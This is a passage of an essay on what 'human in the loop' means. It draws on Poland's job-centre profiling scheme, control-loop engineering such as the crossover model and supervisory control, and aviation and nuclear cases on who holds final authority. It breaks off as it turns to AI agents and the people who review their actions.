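# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: its technical meaning and the case for a political one

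## What "human in the loop" means and what is in dispute

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated system's output takes effect. Aerospace engineers were writing about the "man in the loop" by the 1960s. The phrase now appears in rules and promises about welfare offices, weapons, hospitals and software assistants, usually to reassure people that somebody is still in charge. How far that reassurance is justified depends on details the phrase leaves out, and people disagree about which details matter.

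### A clerk and a score

A well-documented example comes from Poland, where job centres used a program between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. The program used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from the person's registration, such as age, gender and education, and a clerk entered the other sixteen during an interview, picking each answer from a set list. The software converted the answers into points, ran them through a formula and recommended a profile, which the clerk then accepted or changed. This choice mattered because the second profile got most of the resources, while job centres had little to offer people in the third, who faced difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas.

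Formally, a clerk could change only the profile of the person across the desk, though some clerks also adjusted the answers they typed in to steer the result. The labour ministry chose the questions, the points and the cut-offs, and clerks had no say in them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports, from the ministry's internal documents, that officials tuned the formula to split the unemployed 20–60–20 across the three profiles. They later switched to 15–70–15, which by the ministry's own estimate affected the classification of hundreds of thousands of people.

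The clerks rarely overrode the computer. Early statistics put the rate at just under 1 case in 100, and later research put corrections below 4%. A low rate proves little by itself, since good recommendations would also produce one. But 44% of local job centres told the government's evaluators that profiling was useless in their daily work, so it is hard to believe that the clerks simply agreed with it. Niklas attributes the low rate to lack of time and fear of trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Clerks also had to justify a decision only when they departed from the computer's advice. Sztandar-Sztanderska, in *How Context Matters* (2025), sorts the pressures on these clerks into four kinds, arising from policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology, which implies that how well a clerk can do the job depends partly on the office.

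The scheme also raises the question of what right anyone had to decide. Even attentive, well-trained and unhurried clerks would have been correcting, one at a time, the results of a formula that officials had built to produce fixed shares. Parliament's statute required job centres to give help appropriate to each person's needs, and the ministry did not tell parliament or the public about the shares. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because of a narrower defect, which better clerks could not have fixed either. It held that the statute, not a government regulation, should have specified which personal data to use.

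### What the loop is

A thermostat is the standard simple example of a feedback loop. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, and switches the heater on or off. It then measures the temperature again, after its own action has affected it. This is a loop because the thermostat uses the result of each action to decide the next.

A person can take the thermostat's place. A pilot sees the aircraft drifting below its height, pulls back on the stick, watches the effect and corrects again. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a volume for NASA subtitled "Man in the Loop", explained that early aircraft were unstable without the pilot's constant corrections. Autopilots later took over the balancing, and the pilot's main job shifted from stabilising the machine to managing it. Smith admitted that the criteria for deciding a person's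 exact role were unclear. A pilot on board was "by convention, given command authority", and the designer then had to give the pilot enough information to exercise judgement and a way to interrupt the automatic controls. The word "authority" therefore appeared early in the engineering literature, but Smith based it on convention rather than deriving it from the analysis of the loop.

Everyday speech has a looser sense. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, with no expectation that they will do anything. In a control loop the person's action goes back and changes the process. A manager who gets a copy of every automated decision is in the loop in the everyday sense and may control nothing at all. (Wilson and colleagues also argue that deployed decision software contains no loop of the engineering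 kind.)

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase has its oldest roots in aviation and simulation. *Simulating Systems Expertise* recounts how, between 1952 and 1954, psychologists and programmers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, simulated an Air Force radar station under attack to study how its crew behaved. In *Man-Machine System Simulation*, Belsley (1963) recommended using highly skilled experts, especially pilots, as the active human element in such experiments. In a man-in-the-loop simulation, a real person supplied the responses rather than a mathematical model of one. By 1989, when Cox and Sizer published *Managing Man-in-the-Loop Simulations*, running these projects had become a management speciality.

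The engineer Thomas Sheridan described what he called supervisory control, in which a computer closes the loop by itself while a person programs it now and then and receives information from it. Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes this definition as an account of the human in the loop. But Sheridan's person supervises the loop from outside, which many later writers would call "on the loop" instead.

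In writing about weapons, "the loop" took on a different meaning. Smith had noted that missile control developed without a man in the loop, meaning that nobody steered the missile or kept it stable in flight. A person could still have ordered the launch, and the military debate came to focus on that order. In that debate, the loop is the sequence of finding a target, deciding and firing, and the person's role is to give permission. The two usages overlapped for a while. Henry's master's thesis, *The Role Of Simulation In The Test And Evaluation* (2005), applied the phrase to a kind of weapon while discussing how simulators could help to test it. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) then predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called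 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quoted that forecast and set out the three-way division between in, on and out of the loop.

"Human in the loop" has another meaning in machine learning, the building of systems that learn from examples. There, the person labels data or corrects the model's mistakes. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* links the phrase most closely with active learning, in which the model selects the examples whose labels would improve it most and a person labels only those. Rahwan observes that anyone who marks an email as spam is helping to correct a model in a small way. The correction affects how the system handles later messages. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop but add that nobody designed it for oversight.

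Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, treats the phrase as belonging to machine learning and only recently applied to weapons. Smith's volume and the Air Force's plan both came before the current wave of AI, so the dates do not support this account. Saxton's practical advice to ask which loop the phrase refers to, and where in it the person sits, still holds.

A person overseeing an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, is often in several loops at once. Suppose a coding agent asks its user for permission to delete a folder. The user is supposed to notice if this would do damage, as a pilot would. They are also authorising a consequential act, like a soldier who gives the command to fire, and their click may be used to train the next model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh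 and Passi, 2026) traces these roles to the aviation, weapons and machine-learning traditions respectively, and describes how they have converged on one person, who is usually also trying to get something else done.

### In, on and out

The three standard terms describe what has to happen before a system acts.

- *In the loop*: a person must act before the system's output takes effect. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, which went on test along the border with North Korea in 2010, could detect people by heat and motion but could not fire until a soldier gave the command.
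- *On the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The C-RAM, a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, works roughly this way, with an operator who holds a veto.
- *Out of the loop*: the system acts and no person can intervene in time. A landmine is the simplest case.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may decide too slowly and need not approve everything. Taking the human out of the loop may suit a craft that cannot stay in regular contact with an operator.

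The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, says that a C-RAM operator has about half a second to override the gun and that few are willing to challenge it. If half a second is too short to intervene, the operator is effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch takes this view and counts a weapon as fully autonomous when its supervision is too limited to matter, even if a person is technically on the loop. Without some such rule, a state could escape a ban by appointing a token supervisor. The US Defense Department's 2012 policy classified weapons differently. As Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the policy, its term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so two officials using different definitions can describe the same gun correctly and appear to contradict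 each other. The labels also describe how a machine is operated more than the machine itself. For example, an engineering journal reported that the SGR-1 also had an automatic mode.

Poland's clerks were in the loop by any of these definitions, because each profile required their approval. But Niklas found that in many places the computer made the final decision.

### Authority, legitimacy and accountability

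*Authority* is the right to decide, and ability is the practical power to intervene. A person can have either without the other. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) said that the humans monitoring the drones would keep both, "the authority and ability to override the system". The Polish clerks had authority over each profile but, with no time and nervous supervisors, little ability to intervene. The ministry plainly had the ability to fix the shares, but its authority to do so is doubtful. Some overseers have neither. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that Ofqual had set up an external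 advisory group with no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

*Legitimacy* is the quality that makes authority rightful. One dispute is over what gives authority that quality, such as a statute, a fair procedure, or the consent of the people affected. *Perceived legitimacy* is the public's belief that authority is rightful, whether or not it is. If most Poles had trusted the profiling scheme, it would have had high perceived legitimacy but the same constitutional defect.

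*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to others who can impose consequences. In the Polish scheme, clerks were accountable mostly to their superiors. A clerk who disagreed with the computer had to justify the disagreement, but the law on profiling gave jobseekers no right to learn how the computer had scored them or to have a human review the result. Many complained through ordinary administrative law instead. The ministry kept the formula secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules under freedom of information law and published them. State auditors later found that the scheme was ineffective and could discriminate.

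### How political is the claim?

The political reading of "human in the loop" is the claim that adequate human control requires both a person able to intervene and rightful authority over the system. People who call oversight political sometimes mean something less demanding, so it helps to distinguish three versions of the claim that differ in strength.

The weakest version of the idea is only that placing people in the loop has political effects, such as shifting blame or making a doubtful system easier to defend. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid answering for the harm. Someone could accept this claim about consequences and still think that a competent reviewer with a working override is all the control a system needs.

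In a stronger version, an institution must answer for the arrangement by justifying its use of the system at all, showing that the reviewers can do what it says they do, and facing consequences if they cannot. Green wants government agencies to meet these requirements. None of this requires a vote, since a court or an auditor can question the institution.

The strongest version requires the public to authorise the arrangement. Green's call for democratic review before an agency adopts an algorithm would partly meet this requirement, and Rahwan would widen the loop from a single operator to society as a whole. The Polish case complicates any simple form of the requirement, because parliament voted for profiling but not on the points, the cut-offs or the 20–60–20 split. Anyone who holds that the public must authorise such systems therefore has to say how much of the software's detail the authorisation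 must cover.

Five views of what makes human control adequate run through the debate, and a person can hold more than one of them:

- The engineering view looks for a working control arrangement, in which a person has the information, the time and the means to change what the system does.
- A view most prominent in the debate on weapons is that a particular person must make the decision and bear responsibility for it.
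- Data protection and AI law contain a view that starts from the person on the receiving end, who has a right to a human decision or at least to human review.
- The institutional view gives the main burden to organisations, through rules, tests, audits and approvals that do not depend on one reviewer's alertness.
- The public-authorisation view holds that control is adequate only if the people who live under the system have authorised it through some public procedure.

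## The engineering view: a person as part of a control loop

The US Army's 1907 specification for a flying machine required it to steer in every direction without difficulty and to be "at all times under perfect control and equilibrium". *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes the line as early evidence that designers knew an aircraft had to suit its pilot. The requirement did not address who had the right to fly the machine or to send it anywhere, and the best case for keeping "human in the loop" as a purely technical term starts from that omission.

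A test pilot can check control in the Army's sense. A loop is stable if a passing disturbance dies away instead of growing, is safe if the machine stays within limits that the designers have written down, and performs well if the machine stays close to its target. Any of these can fail even if everybody has authorised the pilot, because corrections that come half a second too late can still cause a crash. A defender of the technical meaning can add that political conditions would make the phrase less useful, because a regulator can measure whether an operator is able to stop a machine in time, but people will dispute whether the operator's authority is rightful. So it seems better to keep the phrase for what people can measure and to argue about legitimacy separately.

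This position treats politics as a separate question, which may still be important. Whether the position is right depends on whether stability, safety and performance are enough to specify adequate control. These criteria cover more than most people outside engineering would guess.

### Once round the loop

A thermostat's setting and a pilot's intended height are both target values. *Manual Control II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, labels the target "what you want" and the measurement "where you are". If the target height is 3,000 metres and the measured height is 2,950, the error is 50 metres, and the correction is whatever the controller does to reduce it. Wind also moves the aircraft, so the next measurement reflects both the wind and the correction.

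McRuer and Krendel describe a stripped-down laboratory version. A person watches a screen that shows only the error and tries to hold it at zero with a small, stiff stick gripped between thumb and forefinger. The target moves in a seemingly random way, so the person cannot memorize its path. An analogue computer simulates the vehicle, which lets the experimenters change how the vehicle responds to the stick and see how the person responds to the change.

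| What the stick set | What the person did with the error | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's position | Smoothed it, moving the stick in line with the accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| The vehicle's rate of movement | Copied it onto the stick, larger or smaller | 0.14 s |
| The rate of movement, in a vehicle that tended to run away | Copied it, sooner | 0.07 s |
| The vehicle's acceleration | Responded to how fast it was changing | 0.43 s |

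A relatively untrained volunteer produced the results for position, and a professional flying instructor produced the rest. With only one or two subjects, these results are illustrations, though McRuer and Krendel had three decades of other measurements to draw on. Steering a car at moderate speed resembles the rate-of-movement case. Turning a spacecraft with its dampers off resembles the acceleration case, where the person has to anticipate, which takes time.

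People evidently change their behaviour to suit the machine. Before the Second World War two British researchers had concluded that this made a mathematical treatment of piloted flight almost impossible, since a law that fitted a pilot in one aircraft would not fit the same pilot in another. The way round the problem was to describe the pilot and the aircraft together. When the aircraft changes, the pilot changes to compensate, and the combination stays much the same. This is the crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed:

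Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

- Y_p describes the person: how strongly, and how late, an error at each frequency comes out as a movement of the stick. Y_c describes the vehicle in the same way.
- ω is the frequency of the error, in radians per second. A full cycle is about 6.28 radians, so 4 rad/s is a slow wobble of roughly two cycles every three seconds.
- j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing along with size. Dividing by jω makes the response weaker at higher frequencies and puts it a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind the error.
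- τ is the effective delay in seconds. It covers seeing, thinking and moving, plus any lag in the equipment. The term e^(−jωτ) makes the response later without making it weaker.
- ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the response is exactly as large as the error. Below it the loop corrects errors well, and far above it the feedback has almost no effect. A person who corrects more forcefully raises ω_c.

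### What delay does

A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction. By the time the pilot pulls the nose up to correct a dip, the nose is already rising, and the pull makes the rise worse. If a correction this late is at least as large as the error, the swings do not die out.

Half a cycle is 180 degrees. In the crossover model the division by jω uses up 90 of them, which leaves 90 for the delay. The part still unused at the crossover frequency is the phase margin:

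phase margin = 90° − (ω_c × τ, converted from radians to degrees)

For a pilot working at a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds a phase lag of 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. That leaves a margin of about 44 degrees, so the loop is comfortably stable. If the delay doubles to 0.4 seconds, the lag grows to 1.6 radians, or about 92 degrees, and no margin is left. The loop is then unstable, and every correction adds to the next swing. The longest delay this pilot can have before the loop becomes unstable is about 0.39 seconds.

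The MIT slides give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as the typical human delay. A slow computer or a long radio link that added another 0.2 seconds could therefore make a competent pilot cause the oscillation, with no change in the pilot's training, attention or authority.

The pilot can make the loop stable again by correcting more gently. At 2 rad/s, a delay of 0.4 seconds leaves the same 44 degrees as before. But a gentle pilot follows the target less closely, and McRuer and Krendel estimate how much less with a rule of thumb they call the "1/3 Law". The mean squared error, as a share of the target's mean squared movement, is about one third of (ω_i/ω_c)², where ω_i is the highest frequency in the target's movement. For a target that moves at up to 1 rad/s, halving ω_c from 4 to 2 doubles the typical error, from about 14% of the target's movement to about 29%. Whether that error is acceptable depends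 on the task, such as holding a cruising height or refuelling from a tanker.

Real aircraft get into these oscillations. In 1992 a prototype of the F-22 fighter pitched up and down above a runway in California, with the pilot's corrections feeding the motion, until it hit the ground. Even an aircraft with little tendency to oscillate can become unstable if the pilot responds too strongly. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) gives one such case, in which the pilot responds in simple proportion to the error. The loop is stable only up to a certain strength of response, and beyond that, trying harder makes the oscillation worse.

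One point carries over to a person who checks decisions on a screen. A correction can be right and still do harm by coming late, and stronger powers to intervene don't make it arrive sooner. The equation itself doesn't carry over, since a benefits clerk, for example, has no crossover frequency. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) notes that the equation applies only to a range of frequencies around the crossover, and that engineers use other models for conditionally stable aircraft or for several loops at once. The equation also assumes a well-practised person giving full attention to a single display, and even then it leaves some small random movements unexplained. The MIT slides call human modelling "notoriously problematic" except for manual tracking tasks.

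McRuer and Krendel also insist that all this adapting causes the person stress, demands concentration and leaves less capacity for the unexpected. They saw the pilot as an "active, sophisticated, and knowledgeable system component", and designers who took that seriously had a reason to stop using pilots for steady balancing.

### From pilot to supervisor

If the delay between a person and a machine is too long for the person to close the loop, a computer next to the machine can close it instead. Undersea work made this delay a pressing problem in the 1970s. Divers had reached depths at which the work was killing them, and remotely operated vehicles were clumsy, with murky pictures and slow communication. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how an operator might direct such vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying amounts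 of computer help. For semi-autonomous machines, they proposed supervisory control, which leaves continuous corrections to the computer.

Sheridan's standard picture has two computers. Inagaki (稲垣, 2018), in *監視制御とは* (roughly, "What is supervisory control?"), explains that the upper one interprets the person's instructions, passes them down to the lower one, and presents the state of the machine in a form people can understand. The lower one sits close to the machine and runs the feedback loop.

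A robot arm that researchers at MIT built in the late 1970s shows the division of work between operator and computer. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut once, recorded the position, and entered a short program that made the arm grip the nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated. Otherwise, the nut was off and the program ended. The computer controlled all the turning and testing, but the operator had chosen the task and the force threshold, and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

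The system has two loops, one inside the other. The computer runs the inner loop many times a minute, and the operator runs the outer one by looking at the results and changing the program. Sheridan's supervisor is "on" the inner loop but in the outer one. This is why Wilson and colleagues can still count the supervisor as a human in the loop, whose instructions travel back to the motors. Anyone who asks which loop a person is in should also ask how fast that loop runs.

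Industry has used the same arrangement for decades. In a power grid, a chemical works or a water-treatment plant, according to IEEE's *Supervisory Control*, local controllers close the fast loops, and a supervisory layer above sends them target values, called "setpoints". Large sites add further layers, each working on a longer time horizon than the one below. Each loop's target is thus the output of the loop above it. An operator in a control room may change the temperature of a reaction without touching a valve, and someone at the company's head office may change the operator's target.

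### Ten levels and four functions

Supervisory control covers a lot of ground, from an operator who approves each step to one who reads about it afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank produced a scale to tell these apart, and it is still the ancestor of most others. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter, sets out Sheridan's simplified version from 1992:

| Level | What the computer does |
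|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that |
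| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight because it separates being in the loop from being on the loop. If the operator is asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and informing the operator helps only if there is still time to stop or undo the action.

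The scale has lasted because it gives designers definite options to choose between. An article in the aviation safety library SKYbrary used it to place new decision aids for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5, at a time when aircraft had carried autopilots for many years. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), on assistants built into cars, reduces the scale to five levels, including "System performs task with user approval" and "System performs task pending user veto".

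However, a single number for a whole system doesn't show how automation can vary between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Inagaki gives examples of all four. Radar acquires information. A cockpit display analyses information when it marks the point where a descent should begin. A collision-avoidance system selects a decision when it tells the pilots to climb, and a photocopier implements an action when it sorts and staples.

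His most telling example comes from the first function, acquiring information. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft's sensors detect it at once, but the fire bell may stay silent until, for example, the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since it reached the speed at which the crew commits to flying. The delay is sensible because past that speed a startled crew that tries to stop is usually in more danger than one that keeps going. On the scale of ten levels, the pilots would look firmly in command because they have full authority over the decision, but a filter that somebody else designed controls what they know.

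Any claim that a human "makes the final decision" concerns only one of the four functions. The person who selects the decision may depend entirely on a computer for the information and the analysis, so a low level of automation in decision selection doesn't show how automated the other functions are.

How should a designer share out the functions? In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a famous list of what each side did better. People had the edge in improvising, in recognising patterns and in exercising judgment, and machines in speed, force and repetition. Inagaki describes two cruder methods that designers also use. One is to automate everything possible and leave the remainder to people, and the other is to pick whichever is cheaper. The remainder can be an odd collection of tasks that makes no sense as a job. Even the Fitts approach has trouble, because a person who is better at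 a task in the morning may be worse at it after ten hours. Parasuraman and his colleagues add that automation does "not merely supplant but changes human activity", so nobody can subtract the automated tasks and assume that the rest of the job stays as it was. (The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made a related point in 1983, that operators who seldom act by hand lose the skill of doing so.)

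One response is to let control move back and forth between the person and the computer. Pilots usually handle both steering and height during take-off, hand one or both to the autopilot in the climb and the cruise, and take one back for the descent. Inagaki calls this trading control. In sharing control, by contrast, the person and the computer work on the same function together, as with power steering. Trading raises the awkward question of who decides when to trade, and the answer depends partly on how busy the person is.

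### One operator, twenty vehicles

Suppose a company runs self-driving delivery vehicles that call an operator when they get stuck. Each vehicle needs help twice an hour, for a minute and a half each time. Twenty vehicles then need 20 × 2 × 1.5 = 60 minutes of help an hour, which takes all of one operator's time.

The company could truthfully tell the public that a human supervises every vehicle. But even twenty vehicles are too many, because the calculation leaves the operator no time to rest, hand over between shifts or spot a vehicle that has gone wrong without calling. It also assumes that the operator understands each situation instantly. If working out where the vehicle is and what is blocking it takes half a minute, each call lasts two minutes, and fifteen vehicles take up the operator's whole hour.

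Waits grow long well before calls fill the operator's hour, because calls bunch together. In a standard queueing model, which assumes that calls arrive at random and their lengths are exponentially distributed, the average wait before the operator answers is the average call length multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the operator's time that calls take up. With ten vehicles, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is a minute and a half. With sixteen, ρ is 0.8 and the wait is six minutes, and with eighteen the wait is thirteen and a half minutes. With twenty, if the vehicles go on calling at the same rate, the queue grows without limit.

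A six-minute wait is a nuisance for a vehicle parked at the kerb, but a vehicle that needs a decision while it is moving effectively has no operator. This wait is the delay τ on a longer timescale, and the remedy is again a change in design. The company can employ more operators, build vehicles that get stuck less often, or make sure that a vehicle can wait safely. Telling operators to be more careful would lengthen each call and make the queue worse.

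A regulator could quite easily turn this into a requirement by setting a maximum wait and auditing the call records. This is a strength of the engineering view, because a rule that only requires "human supervision" would let the company add a twenty-first vehicle.

### Who has the final say

In 1974 the US Air Force began sponsoring research at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The researchers at first wanted only to get the technology to work. According to Inagaki's history, they then found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Good information and plenty of time do not remove this problem, so somebody has to set a rule for whether the pilot or the computer prevails.

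The usual answer in aviation is that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether this is right depends on the context, and they use a car to show why. The vehicle in front brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A computer could sound a warning, or it could apply the brakes itself. The probability that braking prevents the accident is

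P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking)

The chance that a warning prevents the accident also depends on a third factor, the probability that the driver responds in time. Since multiplying by a probability can't increase the result, a warning can never do better than automatic braking. Say the computer recognises 95% of dangers and is right 99% of the time about an inactive driver, and that drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 94% of these accidents and the warning prevents 75%.

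The two designs produce false alarms equally often, but a false warning annoys the driver, while false braking can cause a rear-end collision. Because safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones, false brakings can outnumber real emergencies even if the computer rarely errs. If it mistakes one safe moment in 10,000 for an emergency, and a real emergency with an inattentive driver comes up once in 100,000 such moments, there will be about ten false brakings for every real emergency. These figures are invented, but the formulas are Inagaki and Sheridan's. A designer can use probability theory to estimate how many of each to expect, but not to decide how many frightened drivers and dented bumpers are acceptable for each crash prevented.

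Inagaki and Sheridan also distinguish two ways for a computer to resist a driver's action, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up. With "hard" protection, the car briefly ignores the steering wheel. With "soft" protection, the wheel stiffens, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder.

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, also disagree about whether pilots should be able to override the computer's limits. On Airbus aircraft with electronic controls, the computers in normal operation prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling hard enough to stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls grow heavier as the aircraft nears its limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them. Airbus's approach helps when a mountain appears ahead, because the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and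 get the steepest safe climb without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. Boeing's approach helps in an emergency the designers didn't foresee, when damaging the aircraft might be better than hitting something.

Accidents support both views. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 on its way to Perth twice pitched its nose down when the flight computers acted on false readings of the wing's angle to the air, and more than a hundred people were hurt. The pilots were pulling back on the controls, but for a moment this had no effect. On the other hand, a Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali in Colombia in 1995 after its crew had responded at once to a ground-proximity alarm. They had applied full power but forgotten that the speed brakes, panels on the wing that slow the aircraft, were still out. Inagaki believes that automatic retraction of the brakes could have prevented the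 crash, and it is hard to see why a pilot would want full power and speed brakes together.

In nuclear power plants, by contrast, sensors monitor the reactor, and if enough of them show a reading past its limit, the control rods go in automatically. Operators can always shut the reactor down manually, but they normally cannot stop an automatic shutdown once it has begun, because designers build the protection system to complete any action it starts. German plants go further and rely on automatic systems for the first thirty minutes of an accident, when no safety function should depend on operator action.

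The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania helps explain the caution. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as intended, and emergency pumps then started to supply cooling water. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think that the system held too much water. They had the authority and the means to intervene, and they cut the flow back. As a result, about half the core melted.

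So the human's decision is final only when it is to shut down. This makes sense for a reactor because shutdown is a fairly safe state. A needless shutdown loses the owner some electricity, while a missed one may contaminate a region. An aircraft at 36,000 feet has no such safe state, which is a good reason aviation can't simply copy the nuclear rule.

Collision avoidance is the best example of what happens when the rule itself is unclear. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which uses radio signals to work out whether another aircraft is on a collision course. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate, and one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki put these orders at level 4 on the scale, a single suggestion, because the equipment was not connected to the flight controls and pilots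 could disregard an order when they were certain it was wrong.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, signalled the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots kept following the controller and the Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

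Every loop included a human: the controller was watching and able to intervene, and both crews were flying their aircraft and following instructions. But the Tupolev was receiving instructions from both the controller and TCAS, and the two were not coordinated. The controller's screen did not show TCAS instructions, and TCAS coordinates with the unit on the other aircraft, not with a controller. German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction should prevail were incomplete and partly contradictory. Many Western crews had learned to follow TCAS, while the Tupolev's operating manual gave great weight to the controller. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way seventeen months earlier.

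In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS order even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once pilots report that they are following an order, the controller must not try to change their path until the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

The change left the system at the same level on the ten-level scale, because the equipment still produced one spoken instruction and a pilot still had to move the controls. But it changed whose instruction the pilot had to obey. (Airbus later introduced an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself, which does move the system up the scale.) The levels describe who does what, but not who is entitled to overrule whom. A designer needs both facts, and so does anyone trying to work out afterwards who was at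 fault. Inagaki and Sheridan make a similar point about blame. They doubt that it is wise to hold a person responsible just because the designers had assigned them all the authority, when that person had almost no time to act.

The engineering analysis of Überlingen is convincing but incomplete. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart that night if both crews had followed the same rule, whether it gave priority to TCAS or to the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed beneath it. But the pilots had no shared rule. There is a strong technical case for giving TCAS priority, since it reacts faster than a controller and coordinates both aircraft. That case alone could not bind a Russian crew, a Swiss controller and an American manufacturer to the same rule.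 They needed an organisation that governments had already agreed to follow, and that organisation had not acted clearly enough before the accident.

Target values also come from outside. In McRuer's experiments, the experimenter supplied the target, and the equation does not depend on whether it was a sensible one. Poland's labour ministry tuned its profiling formula to a target of splitting the unemployed 20–60–20. An engineer could have tested how closely the formula kept to that split and how quickly it returned to it after a wave of redundancies. The results would have been the same whether parliament had debated the split for a year or an official had chosen it arbitrarily.

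A defender of the technical meaning can accept all of this and reply that every engineer works to someone else's specification. The client chooses the target, the authorities choose the priority rule, and the engineer is responsible for whether the loop works. Some political writers have tried to extend feedback theory to the choice of targets, but that is a different project. The reply works well for aircraft, where pilots, passengers and governments want almost the same thing and ICAO exists to settle the remaining differences. It is weaker where the people inside the system disagree with the people running it about the target, because even a loop that works perfectly is then designed to meet only one group's target.

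## Decision software and AI agents: what a reviewer adds

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" for decision software because such a system draws its information from many places, and the decision doesn't routinely flow back to them. A pilot is in a loop because each correction moves the aircraft and the next instrument reading shows the effect. But when a bank clerk approves a loan that a computer has recommended, the approval goes out to the applicant, and usually nothing comes back before the next application arrives. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of loops that makes such a system look good while leaving unclear what the person in it does.

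### Is there a loop at all?

The objection is mostly right for a reviewer working through a pile of cases, but many decision systems do have a return path on a longer timescale. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) treats machine-learning decision systems as closed loops, in which the outcome of a decision can affect parts of the process that produced it. A bank that retrains its model on last year's loans has a loop like this, but the feedback is incomplete because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

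The reviewer is often outside that longer loop. Poland's labour ministry could look at the results of its profiling formula and adjust it, but a clerk who corrected one jobseeker's profile did not change the formula. To bring the clerks into the loop, the ministry would have had to collect their corrections and act on them.

An AI agent reads the result of each action before it chooses the next, and a user's refusal can change what it does a second later. This is a real loop within a single task, so the objection holds for loan scoring but not for a coding agent. The questions Wilson and colleagues recommend apply to both: is the system learning or making decisions, what effect does the person have, and what is the evidence for that effect?

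### A program that consults a person

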